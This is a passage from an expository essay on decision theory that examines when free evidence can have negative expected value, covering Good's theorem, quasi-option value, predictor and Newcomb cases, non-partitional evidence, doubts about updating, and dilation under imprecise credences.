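| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Waiting is better when 1.5β is more than 1, that is, when β is above 2/3. In the first row, the evidence is worth 0.45 and the loss from delay is 0.10, so waiting gains 0.35. In the second row, the evidence is worth 0.25 and the loss from delay is 0.50, so the planner should go ahead now, even though the project is irreversible and the news will be perfect.

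Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes quasi-option value as the expected maximum minus the maximum expectation, the same difference as in Good's theorem, and shows in the same way that it is never negative. Waiting can still be the worse choice when quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found that the economist A. M. Freeman had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preserving land. Freeman had noticed that the net benefit can be negative and concluded that quasi-option value can be negative too. Fisher and Hanemann also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible act may still be the right one. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of development, and the planner then weighs them against the costs as usual.

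Arrow and Fisher were right that ignoring future evidence biases a decision. In their set-up, a planner who replaces the uncertain benefits with their average may understate the case for waiting but never overstates it. In the first row of Traeger's example, such a planner values building now at 1 and waiting at 0.90, and so builds too early. The bias matters only when it is large enough to change the choice, which it is not in the second row.

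The size of the gain also depends on what the planner would do without the news. In the first row, the news is worth 0.45 to a planner who will wait anyway, but only 0.35 to one who could otherwise go ahead now, since that planner would get 1 without the news. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, separates these two quantities. In this example, the 0.35 is also what the literature on investment, following Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, calls the option value. Hanemann adds that some conclusions about quasi-option value need changing when the planner can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing.

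Waiting doesn't always bring evidence. If a planner can learn about a development only by starting it, the case for doing some of it now is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann's example is oil off the California coast, where finding out if there is enough to sell requires drilling exploratory wells. They think this is uncommon for the questions that quasi-option value usually concerns, such as what a wild area is worth, since biologists can study its plants without anyone building on it. How much the planner has to develop in order to learn also matters, because a few test wells commit an oil company to far less than a full field does.

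Holding off does not always keep options open, either. Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, observe that environmental policy involves irreversible costs on both sides. Money spent on cutting pollution may be impossible to recover, which favours a later or weaker policy, but damage from pollution may be impossible to repair, which favours an earlier or stronger one. Waiting can mean delaying either the spending or the pollution, and the formula gives neither special status. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about holding back from an action that looks good in order to preserve option value. Delay often loses much of the benefit, and sometimes nothing like the original action is available later.

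## Checking that the theorem's assumptions hold

Evidence that costs no money and causes no delay can still have negative expected value, because Good's theorem assumes more than that the evidence is free. Even someone with precise credences who maximises expected utility has to check whether gathering the evidence changes the payoffs or the states, whether the possible answers form a partition, and whether they can expect to update properly.

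### Does looking change the payoffs or the states?

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* borrows an example about a spoiled crime novel from Bradley and Steele. Suppose a reader values the novel at 10 if they don't know who the villain is and at 3 if they do, and values a biography at 6. They get 10 if they choose now, but if they read a plot summary first, they will switch to the biography and get 6.

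When applying the formula, it is easy to miss that the possible answers can fail to form a partition. Suppose a summary of a mystery novel reveals that the butler is the villain. Given only that the butler is the villain, the reader still expects to enjoy the novel, because it is suspenseful whoever the villain is, as long as the reader doesn't know. The formula therefore values the novel at 10 after every answer, and reading the summary seems harmless. But someone who reads the summary learns both that the butler did it and that they now know it. An accurate list of answers has to include the second fact, and then the answers no longer form a partition, because none of them is true if the reader doesn't read the summary.

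The post concludes that in realistic cases the answers *never* form a partition, since people who learn something usually notice that they have learned it. That seems right, but it is often harmless. The walker who hears a forecast also learns that they have heard it, but neither the rain nor the pleasure of the walk depends on that. So one has to check whether any state, or anything the person values, depends on their knowing the answer. A commenter on the post suggests that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. On that description the payoffs don't change, but learning the spoiler removes the option of reading the novel unspoiled, and the theorem also assumes that looking leaves the available acts unchanged.

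Choosing to look can also be evidence about something it doesn't affect. In another case from the post, someone must take a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining, which has nothing to do with the boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1 in the black box if she expected the person to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected them not to, and left the other box empty. The person has credence 0.5 in each prediction and follows causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about and holds fixed whatever the act can't affect.

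If they don't look out of the window, they will take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If they do look, they will infer that the predictor expected it and take the black box, which by their present credences is worth only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. So they should not look. Learning that they had looked would mislead them, whatever the weather.

The verdict depends on that credence of 0.5. If their credence that the predictor expected them to look is *q*, looking is worth *q* and not looking is worth 2(1 − *q*), so they should look if *q* is above 2/3. Someone about to look has some reason to think that a reliable predictor foresaw it, so it may be hard to keep the credence at 0.5 while deciding.

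Choosing *without* looking can also provide evidence. Suppose a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a person would take if they had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. Somebody who saw her do it offers the person a note naming the box with the money, and the person has credence 0.9 that the note is right. If they ignore the note, they will get $1, because they will take the box the psychologist filled. If they read it, they will take the box it names, which is worth $0.90 in expectation. The proof's formula for the value of choosing now is wrong in this case. It gives $0.50, because the person thinks each box equally likely to hold the dollar, but they can count on getting $1.

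### Newcomb's problem and Nielsen's theorem

The best-known puzzle about predictors is Newcomb's problem. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the person to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is in the boxes. Jeffrey's theory, called evidential decision theory, values an act by the results one should expect given that one does it, and so recommends taking only the opaque box.

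Now suppose the person may look inside the opaque box first, and the predictor took into account how they would respond to this offer. Whatever they see, taking both boxes will be worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so a person who looks will take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box without looking has an evidential expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Looking and then taking both has an evidential expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Under evidential decision theory, the person should therefore not look, even though looking is free and would show them whether the box contains the $1,000,000.

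The formula for choosing later gives too high a value for looking when applied to such a person. If they are confident that they will refuse to look and take one box, their credence that the opaque box is full is about 0.99, and the formula gives looking a value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. But almost everyone who looks finds the box empty. A follower of causal decision theory loses nothing by looking, since they would take both boxes anyway.

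Pettigrew reports that Michael Nielsen proved in 2024 exactly which theories of this general type always value information. In these theories a person evaluates an act by supposing that they do it, adjusting their credences to fit, and calculating expected utility with the adjusted credences. The theories differ in how they adjust the credences. Evidential decision theory discards every possibility in which the person does something else and scales up the credences in the rest. The alternative, *imaging*, moves the credence in each possibility to whatever would have happened there if the person had done the act. The proportions moved can depend on the possibility and the act, but not on anyone's credences.

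In one possibility, the opaque box is empty and the person takes both boxes. When we suppose that they take only the opaque box, imaging moves the credence in that possibility to the one in which the box is still empty but they take only that box. The total credence that the box is empty stays the same. Under evidential decision theory, the same supposition makes it much more likely that the box is full.

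Nielsen shows that a decision theory values learning at least as highly as not learning, in every decision and for every partition, if and only if it supposes acts by imaging and the person updates by conditionalization. This is because the first step of Good's proof averages an act's expected utility over the answers. With imaging, the weights P(e) are the same for every act, so we can compare the acts separately for each answer. Evidential decision theory instead weights the answers by P(e | a), which can differ between acts. In Newcomb's problem, the weight on "full" is high for taking one box and low for taking both, so we can't compare the acts this way.

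Nielsen's theorem is consistent with the case of the window, where a causal decision theorist should not look. The theorem compares the two formulas and does not treat looking as an act that might itself be evidence. Someone who supposes acts by imaging still has to ask whether they will learn anything from the fact that they looked.

### Do the possible answers form a partition?

Pettigrew gives a case in which every possible answer is true and leads the person to take a bad bet. He has a handkerchief in his pocket that is rose, teal or ochre, and the person thinks each equally likely. They may ask about the colour. If it is rose or teal, he will say "rose or teal". If it is ochre, he will say "teal or ochre". The person can then take a gamble that pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, or decline it and get 0.

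If the person doesn't ask, the gamble has an expected value of (3 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −1/3, so they decline. If they ask and conditionalize on what he says, teal and one other colour remain, each with credence 1/2. The gamble then has an expected value of (3 − 2) / 2 = 1/2, so they accept the gamble whatever his answer is. By asking, they commit to a gamble that they expected beforehand to lose them 1/3 on average.

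The proof requires the present credence in a state to be the average of the later credences. Here the credence in teal is 1/3 beforehand and is certain to be 1/2 afterwards. The two answers do not form a partition, because both allow teal.

The formula for choosing later also gives the question the wrong value. Because the gamble will look worth 1/2 after either answer, the formula gives 1/2, which is better than 0. Some philosophers, following Skyrms, define the value of gathering evidence by this formula. Pettigrew instead averages what the person will actually get in each state, weighted by their present credences, which here gives −1/3. The two definitions agree when the answers are true and form a partition, and the person conditionalizes. Where they disagree, Pettigrew's seems better, because a person who can foresee the loss should count it.

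In the handkerchief case, a person who knows the rule for the replies should conditionalize on the fact that he *said* "teal or ochre", which he does only if the handkerchief is ochre. They will then decline the bet after that reply and accept it after "rose or teal". This wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal, loses 2 if it is rose and does nothing if it is ochre, for an average of 1/3. The replies form a partition, and the theorem holds for them. So the case is a problem for the theorem only if a person can learn the content of a reply without being able to tell which reply they got. And someone who doesn't know the rule can't be sure of the loss.

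### Evidence that a person cannot fully recognise

Perception may be like that. *The Value of Biased Information*, by Das, imagines someone about to enter a room with a wall that they are 99% sure is red. They give the other 1% to the possibility that the wall is white but looks red under a red light. Many philosophers think that a person who sees a red wall in good light gets as evidence the fact that it is red, not merely that it looks red. Das calls this view evidence externalism. On this view, a person looking at the white wall doesn't have that evidence, because the wall isn't red, but they can't tell that they don't have it.

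In this simple case, the theorem's conclusion still holds even though the two possible bodies of evidence overlap (both allow a red wall). Suppose the person must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and a sure 0.995. Before looking, they prefer the sure payment, since the bet is worth only 0.99. If the wall is red, they learn this and switch to the bet. If it is white, they learn nothing and keep the sure payment. Looking is therefore worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.995 = 0.99995, against 0.995 for not looking.

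The economist John Geanakoplos found in 1989 why some overlaps are harmless. He proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility, for any credences and any decision, if the person conditionalizes and the evidence meets three conditions:

- whatever the person learns is true;
- if they learn something, they also learn that they have learned it;
- any two bodies of evidence they might get either have no possibility in common, or one of them leaves open everything that the other does.

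The red wall case meets all three, since "nothing ruled out" leaves open every possibility that "it is red" does. The handkerchief case meets only the first. For example, "rose or teal" and "teal or ochre" share teal, but neither leaves open every possibility that the other does.

Das then adds a second sense. The person is now 99% sure that the wall is red and made of sandalwood, which they will be able to smell. There is a 0.5% chance that it is sandalwood but white under a red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. So the person already knows that at most one of their senses will mislead them.

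| The wall | Credence beforehand | What the person's evidence leaves open | New credence in "red and sandalwood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, sandalwood | 0.99 | Only red sandalwood | 1 |
| White, sandalwood | 0.005 | Red or white sandalwood | 0.995 |
| Red, ordinary wood | 0.005 | Red wall of either wood | 0.995 |

The person's credence that the wall is red and sandalwood goes up whichever possibility is true, although everything they learn is true. Das calls such an inquiry biased. If they can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and sandalwood and a sure 0.9925, they now prefer the sure payment but will always prefer the bet after entering the room, so they expect to lose 0.0025 by going in first. Das proves that whenever an updating plan is certain to raise a person's credence in something, there is some decision in which they expect to do better by choosing before they learn.

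The case depends on the person knowing that their senses won't both fail. If they gave some credence to a white wall of perfumed ordinary wood, then in that possibility their evidence would rule out nothing and their credence would not rise. Das shows that, when evidence meets Geanakoplos's first two conditions, someone who gives every possibility some credence can be sure of avoiding bias only if, whenever the evidence in two possibilities overlaps, the evidence in some possibility leaves both of those possibilities open.

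Philosophers disagree about whether real evidence ever works like this. Someone who denies evidence externalism can say that the person's only evidence is that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood. The person gets that evidence in all three possibilities, so their credence stays at 0.99, they take the sure payment, and the case is not a counterexample to the theorem. This reply means giving up the idea that looking at a wall can teach people about the wall itself and not just how it looks. Das thinks this idea is attractive enough, and conditionalization plausible enough, that the conflict is a problem for anyone who holds that free evidence is always worth having.

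Ahmed and Salow had already given a counterexample of this type, an unmarked clock that a person can read only roughly. It breaks Geanakoplos's second condition, because the person is left unsure of what they have learned. Das points out that defenders of the theorem can reject the clock example by denying the contested principle about inexact knowledge that it relies on, while his own case doesn't need that principle. Ahmed and Salow consider the objection that people can always tell what their evidence is. They grant that this is plausible, but think their conflicting claim about what a rough glance teaches is equally plausible. Kevin Dorst has identified conditions weaker than a partition that are enough for the theorem. Ahmed and Salow answer that such conditions still exclude the clock, so it is no more obvious that observation satisfies them.

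The claim is only that the theorem is not a platitude, and the dispute supports that. The dispute gives less reason to worry about an ordinary measurement, because someone who weighs a chemical sample or counts the infected organisms in a population knows the possible results in advance and will know which one they got.

### Will the person update properly?

Good also assumed that people are certain they will conditionalize. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that this is stronger than assuming that they will in fact do so. A person who always conditionalizes may still reasonably doubt that they will.

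In Neth's example, Ann will see a coin land twice and can bet on the second flip. She doesn't know if the coin is biased. Her present credence that the second flip will be heads, given that the first is, is 2/3, and the same goes for tails. She can decline to bet, take a modest bet that wins or loses $1, or take a reckless one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she chooses now, no bet has a positive expected value, so her choice is worth $0. If she sees the first flip and conditionalizes, she will take the modest bet on the same side, which is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = $1/3.

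But Ann thinks that she might read too much into one flip. Suppose there is a probability ε that on seeing heads she will become 95% sure of heads next time. (Neth makes it 90%, at which the modest and reckless bets tie.) She will then take the reckless bet, which by her present credences is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −$2. Looking is therefore worth

(1 − ε) × 1/3 − ε × 2,

which is negative when ε is above 1/7. The evidence is relevant and free, and Ann maximises expected utility, but she should refuse it if she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she will overreact.

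Neth also proves that if there is any chance at all that a person will not conditionalize, then in some decision free evidence is expected to harm them. Suppose they now think a claim has probability *r* given E, but after learning E they might have a higher credence *q* in it. If they are offered a bet on the claim that is valid only if E is true and breaks even at a probability between *r* and *q*, they now expect to lose by taking it, but they might take it after learning E. Ann's reckless bet is an example, with *r* = 2/3, *q* = 0.95 and a break-even probability of 10/12. The proof assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to which act is really best. Without this assumption, a person who departed from conditionalization because of flashes of clairvoyance could gain by doing so.

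The result guarantees only that *some* such decision exists, and it may not be the one a person faces. The walker, for example, might worry that any forecast will make them nervous enough to stay in. If the probability of this is ε, consulting the 80% forecaster is worth 5.76(1 − ε) + 2ε, which is more than the 4 from not asking unless ε is above about 0.47. The general method is to assign a probability to choosing each act after each answer, and to value the act by one's *present* credences given that answer. Neth shows that, on the same assumption about mistakes, this method never gives evidence a higher value than Good's formula does.

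Neth argues that rational people need not be sure they will conditionalize. Whether someone will conditionalize is an empirical matter, and a stroke could prevent it. Psychologists have found that people often neglect base rates or expect a coin to make up for a run of heads, and anyone who knows this has reason to think they might do the same. Someone who gives no credence to such failures can't learn to expect them by conditionalizing, even if told that they have just taken a drug that makes them prone to the gambler's fallacy. A person can also be certain that they *ought* to conditionalize while doubting that they will. Someone who expects to forget part of what they now know is in a similar position.

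Neth uses these doubts to explain why it can make sense to grade papers with the names hidden. A grader who knows that George got an A for his first paper has some real evidence about the second. But they may treat it as better evidence than it is, and if they think this likely enough, they do better not to know whose paper it is. Neth gives a similar explanation for refusing a medical test whose result might prompt unnecessary treatment, and for not listening to a manipulative person who tells only truths. He grants that he has no conclusive argument that his explanation is right. For grading, there is another explanation. The university often decides to hide the names, not the grader, and the theorem doesn't cover decisions about whether *someone else* should learn more. Good himself showed this limit in 1974, and Neth mentions it in a footnote.

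Updating properly includes treating the choice one is offered as evidence. In one of Pettigrew's examples, there are three equally likely possibilities, A, B and C, and a person can learn whether C is true. They might then be offered a bet that pays 3 if B is true and loses 2 otherwise, but only if A is true. Someone who overlooks this condition would decline the bet without the evidence, when their credence in B is 1/3, but accept it on learning that C is false, when their credence in B is 1/2, and would lose 2 every time they accepted. Someone who treats the offer as evidence will know that A is true and decline either way. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when one doesn't know which decision one will face, provided that one updates on the decision when it arrives.

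### Evidence that is not certain

Conditionalization applies when a person becomes certain of something, but much evidence doesn't make people certain. The walker might call the forecaster on a bad line and end up only 90% sure that she predicted rain. The standard rule for such cases, Jeffrey's, sets the new credence in a hypothesis to the average of its old credences given each answer, weighted by the new credences in the answers. The walker's credence in rain was 0.63 given a prediction of rain and 0.10 given a prediction of dry weather, so it becomes 0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.58. Conditionalization is the special case in which one answer gets weight 1.

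Graves's extension of Good's theorem covers this kind of updating. Suppose the line will leave the walker 90% sure of one prediction or the other. Their present credence that the forecaster will predict rain is 0.38, and their expected credence after the call must equal it, so they must give probability 0.35 to ending up 90% sure of a rain prediction. In that case they stay in and get 2. Otherwise their credence in rain falls, and they go out for an expected 6.99. The call is worth 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 6.99 = 5.25, less than the 5.76 from a clear line but more than the 4 from not calling.

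The match is essential. If the walker expected the noise to leave them 90% sure of a rain prediction whatever the forecaster said, they would always stay in, and calling would leave them with 2 instead of 4. The extension works if, for every set of credences the person might end up with, they would now adopt those credences on learning only that they were going to have them. The possible sets of credences then take the place of the answers in Good's proof. Ahmed and Salow object that this condition is as open to doubt as the partition assumption. In their view, a rough glance could shift a person's credences in a way that violates the condition and still count as learning.

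### Two replacement principles

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so for free. Suppose someone can bet on heads or tails, and a computer will place the bet. They can program it to bet on heads if it rains tomorrow and tails if not, to do the reverse, or to make the same bet in either case. Making the same bet in either case gives them the two options they already had, so the computer can only add options.

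This is Savage's argument about plans, except that the person never has to learn the answer. The principle therefore needs no assumptions about how people update. It does not need expected utility either, only that the person can rank their options consistently. The principle leads to sensible choices about the handkerchief. A person who lets a machine hear the reply can program it to gamble after "rose or teal" and decline after "teal or ochre". This plan is worth 1/3, whereas asking for themselves and acting on the literal content of the reply is worth −1/3.

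Good's theorem follows from the principle if two other claims hold. Looking must always give the complete answer to some question, and choosing after learning the answer must be equivalent to choosing the best plan beforehand. The wall and the clock are counterexamples to the first claim, and Ann is a counterexample to the second. Ahmed and Salow think their principle is a platitude, but it is less useful to someone who must look in person, with no machine to act for them.

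In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye keeps the advice to look at free evidence but adds a condition about the person. More informative evidence is never worse than less informative evidence, provided that it is free and the person is certain to follow whichever available plan was best beforehand. Ye calls this resoluteness. In ordinary cases, someone who conditionalizes and maximizes expected utility will do this anyway. In the handkerchief case, the plan that was best beforehand differs from the act that is best afterwards, and a resolute person declines the gamble after "teal or ochre" even if it now looks attractive.

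A 90% forecaster also ranks above an 80% one on Ye's argument. Anyone with the better forecast can imitate the worse one by reversing the better forecast at random one time in eight, since 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8. So the better forecast allows every pattern of behaviour that the worse one does, such as taking an umbrella on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. It also allows some patterns that the worse one does not. Ye proves, following Blackwell, that one observation is more informative than another in this sense exactly when it never allows fewer such patterns and sometimes allows more.

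A person who misreads their evidence can still satisfy the condition. Ye treats a plan as a response to what people take their evidence to be, and counts the misreading as noise that makes the observation less informative. But the principle doesn't apply to the crime novel, because Ye counts any effect of learning on the payoffs as a cost. It also excludes cases with predictors and people who doubt they will update rationally.

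Philosophers disagree about whether rational people are resolute. Some, including Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, think that a person who has made the best plan has reason to stick to it even when their preferences change. Others, including Patrick Maher and Teddy Seidenfeld, think that a rational person decides afresh at each point and plans by predicting what they will prefer later. Ye's principle is conditional, so it holds on either view, but fewer people can use it on the second. Ann could use it if she were certain of taking only the modest bet after the first flip, and looking would then be worth $1/3 to her. If she isn't certain, she has to go back to Neth's calculation and allow for the chance that she will take the reckless bet.

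## Imprecise credences and evidence that makes them vaguer

Good's proof assumes that the chooser has one definite credence in each state. The walker's credence in rain was exactly 0.3, but people often have too little evidence to settle on an exact figure. Some philosophers and statisticians think that people in this position should have an imprecise credence, a set of probability functions rather than just one. For them, free evidence can have negative expected value even if the possible answers form a partition and they update without mistakes.

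### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known motivation for imprecise credences is an experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls, each red or black, in proportions the subject doesn't know. The subject prices four bets, each of which pays $100 if a ball drawn from one of the urns is a particular colour. According to *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), people usually give red and black the same price within each urn, but price bets on the unknown urn lower.

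No single credence leads to these prices. If a subject's credence in red from the unknown urn is *r*, the bet on red is worth 100*r* and the bet on black is worth 100(1 − *r*). These are equal only if *r* is 0.5, and then both bets are worth 50, the same as the bets on the 50–50 urn. A set of probabilities can lead to them. Suppose the subject's credence in red from the unknown urn spans 0.3 to 0.7, and they value each bet at its lowest expected value over that range. Both bets on the unknown urn are then worth 30, and the other two are still worth 50. The general rule, gamma-maximin, is to choose the act whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest.

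Ellsberg's experiment is about how people choose, which may not be how they should. People should have imprecise credences, the argument goes, because a credence of 0.5 for both urns treats ignorance of the mixture as if it were knowledge that half the balls are red. A similar problem comes up in medical research. Iskandar (2026) points out in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that two reviews of the evidence may both be defensible and still disagree, so choosing one makes the conclusions look more precise than the evidence warrants.

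Bradley and Steele picture the set as a committee whose members each have precise credences and have to act together. When new evidence comes in, every member conditionalizes on it, and the new imprecise credence is the set of their new credences.

### How learning can spread a credence

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and hidden the result. Let *p* be a proposition unrelated to the coin, about which a bettor knows nothing, so that the bettor's credence in *p* spans 0 to 1. The bettor can learn for free whether "the coin landed heads" and *p* have the same truth value.

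Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, describes a way to set this up, which he credits to Roger White. A friend who knows whether *p* is true paints over both faces of the coin. If *p* is true, he writes "*p*" on the heads side and "not-*p*" on the tails side, and if *p* is false he does the reverse. If the coin lands with "*p*" facing up, either it landed heads and *p* is true, or it landed tails and *p* is false, so the answer is "same". If "not-*p*" faces up, the answer is "different".

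Take a committee member whose credence in *p* is *x*. This member gives probability *x*/2 to heads with *p* true, and (1 − *x*)/2 to tails with *p* false. The probability of "same" is the sum of these, which is 1/2 whatever *x* is. Conditionalization then gives

P(heads | same) = (*x*/2) / (1/2) = *x*,

P(heads | different) = ((1 − *x*)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − *x*.

Before the answer, every member has credence 0.5 in heads. Afterwards, each member's credence in heads is *x* or 1 − *x*, depending on the answer. Because *x* ranges from 0 to 1 across the members, the bettor's credence in heads widens from 0.5 to that whole range whichever answer is given. This widening is called dilation.

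Once the bettor learns "same", heads is true exactly when *p* is, so the bettor must have the same credence in both. A fair coin gives no evidence about *p*, so the credence in *p* can't narrow to 0.5, and the credence in heads has to widen to match it.

Pedersen and Wheeler prove a general condition for dilation in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*. For every possible answer, the members who end up with the lowest credences in the claim must have taken the answer as evidence against it, and those who end up with the highest must have taken it as evidence for it. Although the members agreed about the coin, one who thinks *p* likely takes "same" as a sign of heads, and one who doubts *p* takes it as a sign of tails.

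Evidence less contrived than a painted coin can also make credences vaguer. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white marbles in total, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will come from. Someone's credence that the marble will be black is 0.5, but it spreads to the interval from 0 to 1 when they learn which urn it is.

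### Paying to stay ignorant

The bettor can now buy a bet on the coin that costs 40 and pays 100 on heads. Without the answer, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 for every member, so the bettor accepts. After either answer, it ranges from −40, for a member that gives heads probability 0, to 60, for a member that gives heads probability 1. Declining has an expected value of 0 for every member. Under gamma-maximin, the bettor declines because the bet's lowest expected value, −40, is less than 0.

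The bettor can foresee that learning the answer first would lead to declining, which is worth 0, while choosing now is worth 10. By gamma-maximin, the bettor would therefore pay up to 10 not to hear the answer. This violates the sure-thing principle, because the bettor prefers to accept now but would prefer to decline after either answer, "same" or "different".

Someone might object that Good's theorem applies to each member, so all of them want to hear the answer, and the committee should respect their unanimous view. A member who is certain of *p*, for example, would bet after "same" and decline after "different", for an expected gain of 0.5 × 60 = 30. A member with credence 0.5 in *p* would bet after either answer, for an expected gain of 10. No member would lose by learning if they could bet alone. Bradley and Steele reply that no member can bet alone. Each member knows that the committee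 will decline after either answer, so they all agree that learning is worth 0.

Dilation is harmful only if it widens the range of credences enough to change the choice. The table shows three ranges of credence in *p* for the same bet. Choosing now is worth 10 in every row.

| Credence in *p* | Heads after "same" | Heads after "different" | Choices by gamma-maximin | Lowest value of learning first |
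|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Decline both times | 0 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 | Bet both times | 10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Bet only after "same" | 15 |

In the middle row the credence in heads still dilates, but every member gives heads a probability above 40%, so learning does no harm. In the last row the credence in *p* is imprecise, but the members agree about whether a given answer supports *p* or counts against it, and the answer is worth at least 5 according to every member.

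### Changing the decision rule

Bradley and Steele present the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. It is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence.
2. Imprecise credences can be rational.
3. Every plausible decision rule for imprecise credences sometimes allows a person to pay to avoid free evidence.

Pedersen and Wheeler report that Seidenfeld accepts dilation and blames gamma-maximin for the trouble. Bradley and Steele also reject gamma-maximin, in favour of a more permissive rule that excludes an option only if some other option has higher expected utility on every probability function in the bettor's set. Before the answer, the bet has higher expected utility than declining on every function, so the bettor has to accept. After either answer, it has higher expected utility on some functions and lower on others, so the bettor may accept or decline.

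This makes it harder to value learning, because the bettor can't predict the later choice. Bradley and Steele list, for each member, everything that learning might lead to. For a member certain of *p*, there are four possibilities: the bettor declines both times (worth 0), bets both times (10), bets only after "same" (30), or bets only after "different" (−20). Choosing now is worth 10, which is better than some of these and worse than others. So neither learning first nor choosing now beats the other, and both are permissible.

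Bradley and Steele prove that, under this rule, learning free evidence is always permissible. After each answer, the acts that the committee might choose include whichever act a given member thinks best. The committee might therefore act on that member's credences throughout, and by Good's theorem the member expects this to be at least as good as choosing now. So no member expects avoiding the evidence to be better than every way the committee might act after learning it. They replace the claim that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational with the weaker claim that avoiding it should never be the *only* permissible option.

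Accepting the weaker claim is a large concession. Suppose the only way to avoid the answer is to pay a fee. The rule forbids paying only if, for every member, paying leaves the bettor with less than the worst item on that member's list. For the member who is certain of *p*, the worst item is −20, so the bettor may pay up to 30 to avoid the answer, even though the bet is worth only 10. Someone using gamma-maximin would pay at most 10. A bettor who pays 30 expects to end up with −20, but could have heard the answer, declined the bet and lost nothing.

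Bradley and Steele argue that no rule can do better, because a theory that departs from expected utility has to give up either the assumption that people can rank all their options or an axiom called independence. Independence requires a person who prefers A to B to also prefer "A if Z is true, otherwise C" to "B if Z is true, otherwise C". Suppose someone prefers A to B but has the opposite preference between these two mixtures. If they learn that Z is true, they will choose A, so finding out whether Z is true leaves them with the mixture they like less, and they would pay not to find out. Gamma-maximin gives up independence, and Bradley and Steele's rule gives up the complete ranking.

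Pedersen and Wheeler mention a possible exception, a rule that they say never allows a person to refuse free evidence. Under this rule, an act is permissible if it is best according to at least one member of the set, and the person chooses between permissible acts by following the least informative probability function that makes one of them best. In the coin case, the least informative member has credence 0.5 in *p*, so the bettor bets after either answer and has no reason to avoid learning it. But the same tie-breaker would presumably settle on 0.5 for Ellsberg's unknown urn, so a subject who followed it would have no reason to prefer the known one. The rule preserves the value of evidence by making the person choose much as someone with precise credences would.

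### Choosing a plan and keeping to it

A bettor who can choose a plan beforehand has no reason to avoid the answer. Betting regardless of the answer is worth 10 to every member, and never betting is worth 0. Betting after only one of the answers is worth between −20 and 30, depending on the member. By gamma-maximin, the best plan is to bet regardless, which is worth the same as choosing now, so the answer has a value of 0 rather than −10.

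Iskandar proves this in general for gamma-maximin. If a person judges whole plans in advance, free information never has negative value, provided that the plans include those that ignore it. If those plans are excluded, its value can be negative. For example, a bettor who had to bet after exactly one of the two answers would have a plan whose lowest value is −20, which is 30 worse than betting without the answer. Iskandar thinks the condition holds when people decide which research to fund, because nobody has to act on inconclusive findings.

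The plan is hard to follow because once the bettor hears "same", the lowest expected value of the bet falls to −40, and gamma-maximin then recommends declining. The bettor has to keep to the plan anyway, so the earlier dispute about resolute choosers applies here too. Ye intends the principle about resolute people to cover imprecise credences as well, but it covers them only if the bettor is certain they won't give in.

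Iskandar also distinguishes the value of the information to a person who uses a particular decision rule from the range of values it has under the individual probabilities in the set, which for the coin bet runs from 0 to 20. The value under gamma-maximin can fall outside this range. Suppose there are two acts and two states, and each act gains 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other. For a person who knows nothing about the states, each act has a lowest expected value of −1. Perfect information guarantees a gain of 1, so it is worth 2 under gamma-maximin, but no single probability makes it worth more than 1. If the person can toss a coin to choose between the acts, they can guarantee an expected value of 0 without the information, so it is then worth only 1 under gamma-maximin.

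Iskandar applies both calculations to a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy, combining different sources for how well the drug works, how often patients need hospital care and how many die there. With one standard set of assumptions, perfect information would be worth about £329 per patient. Over the whole set of probabilities, its value ranges from about £84 to about £514, and by gamma-maximin it is worth about £189. Which treatment is preferred also depends on which probabilities in the set one uses. Perfect information would justify a cost of £50 per patient on every probability in the set, but a cost of £250 on only some of them.

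### Giving up imprecise credences

White used the coin to argue against imprecise credences altogether. The bettor knows in advance that their credence in heads will span 0 to 1, whichever answer they get, and that this will happen only because they have learned something. If people should defer to their better-informed future selves, the bettor's credence should already span 0 to 1. But the coin is fair, so their credence should be 0.5.

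The puzzle disappears if the bettor has a precise credence in *p*. If that credence is 0.5, their credence in heads is 0.5 before and after the answer, and they bet either way. If their credence in *p* is 0.9, the answer is worth having, because betting only after "same" is worth 25.

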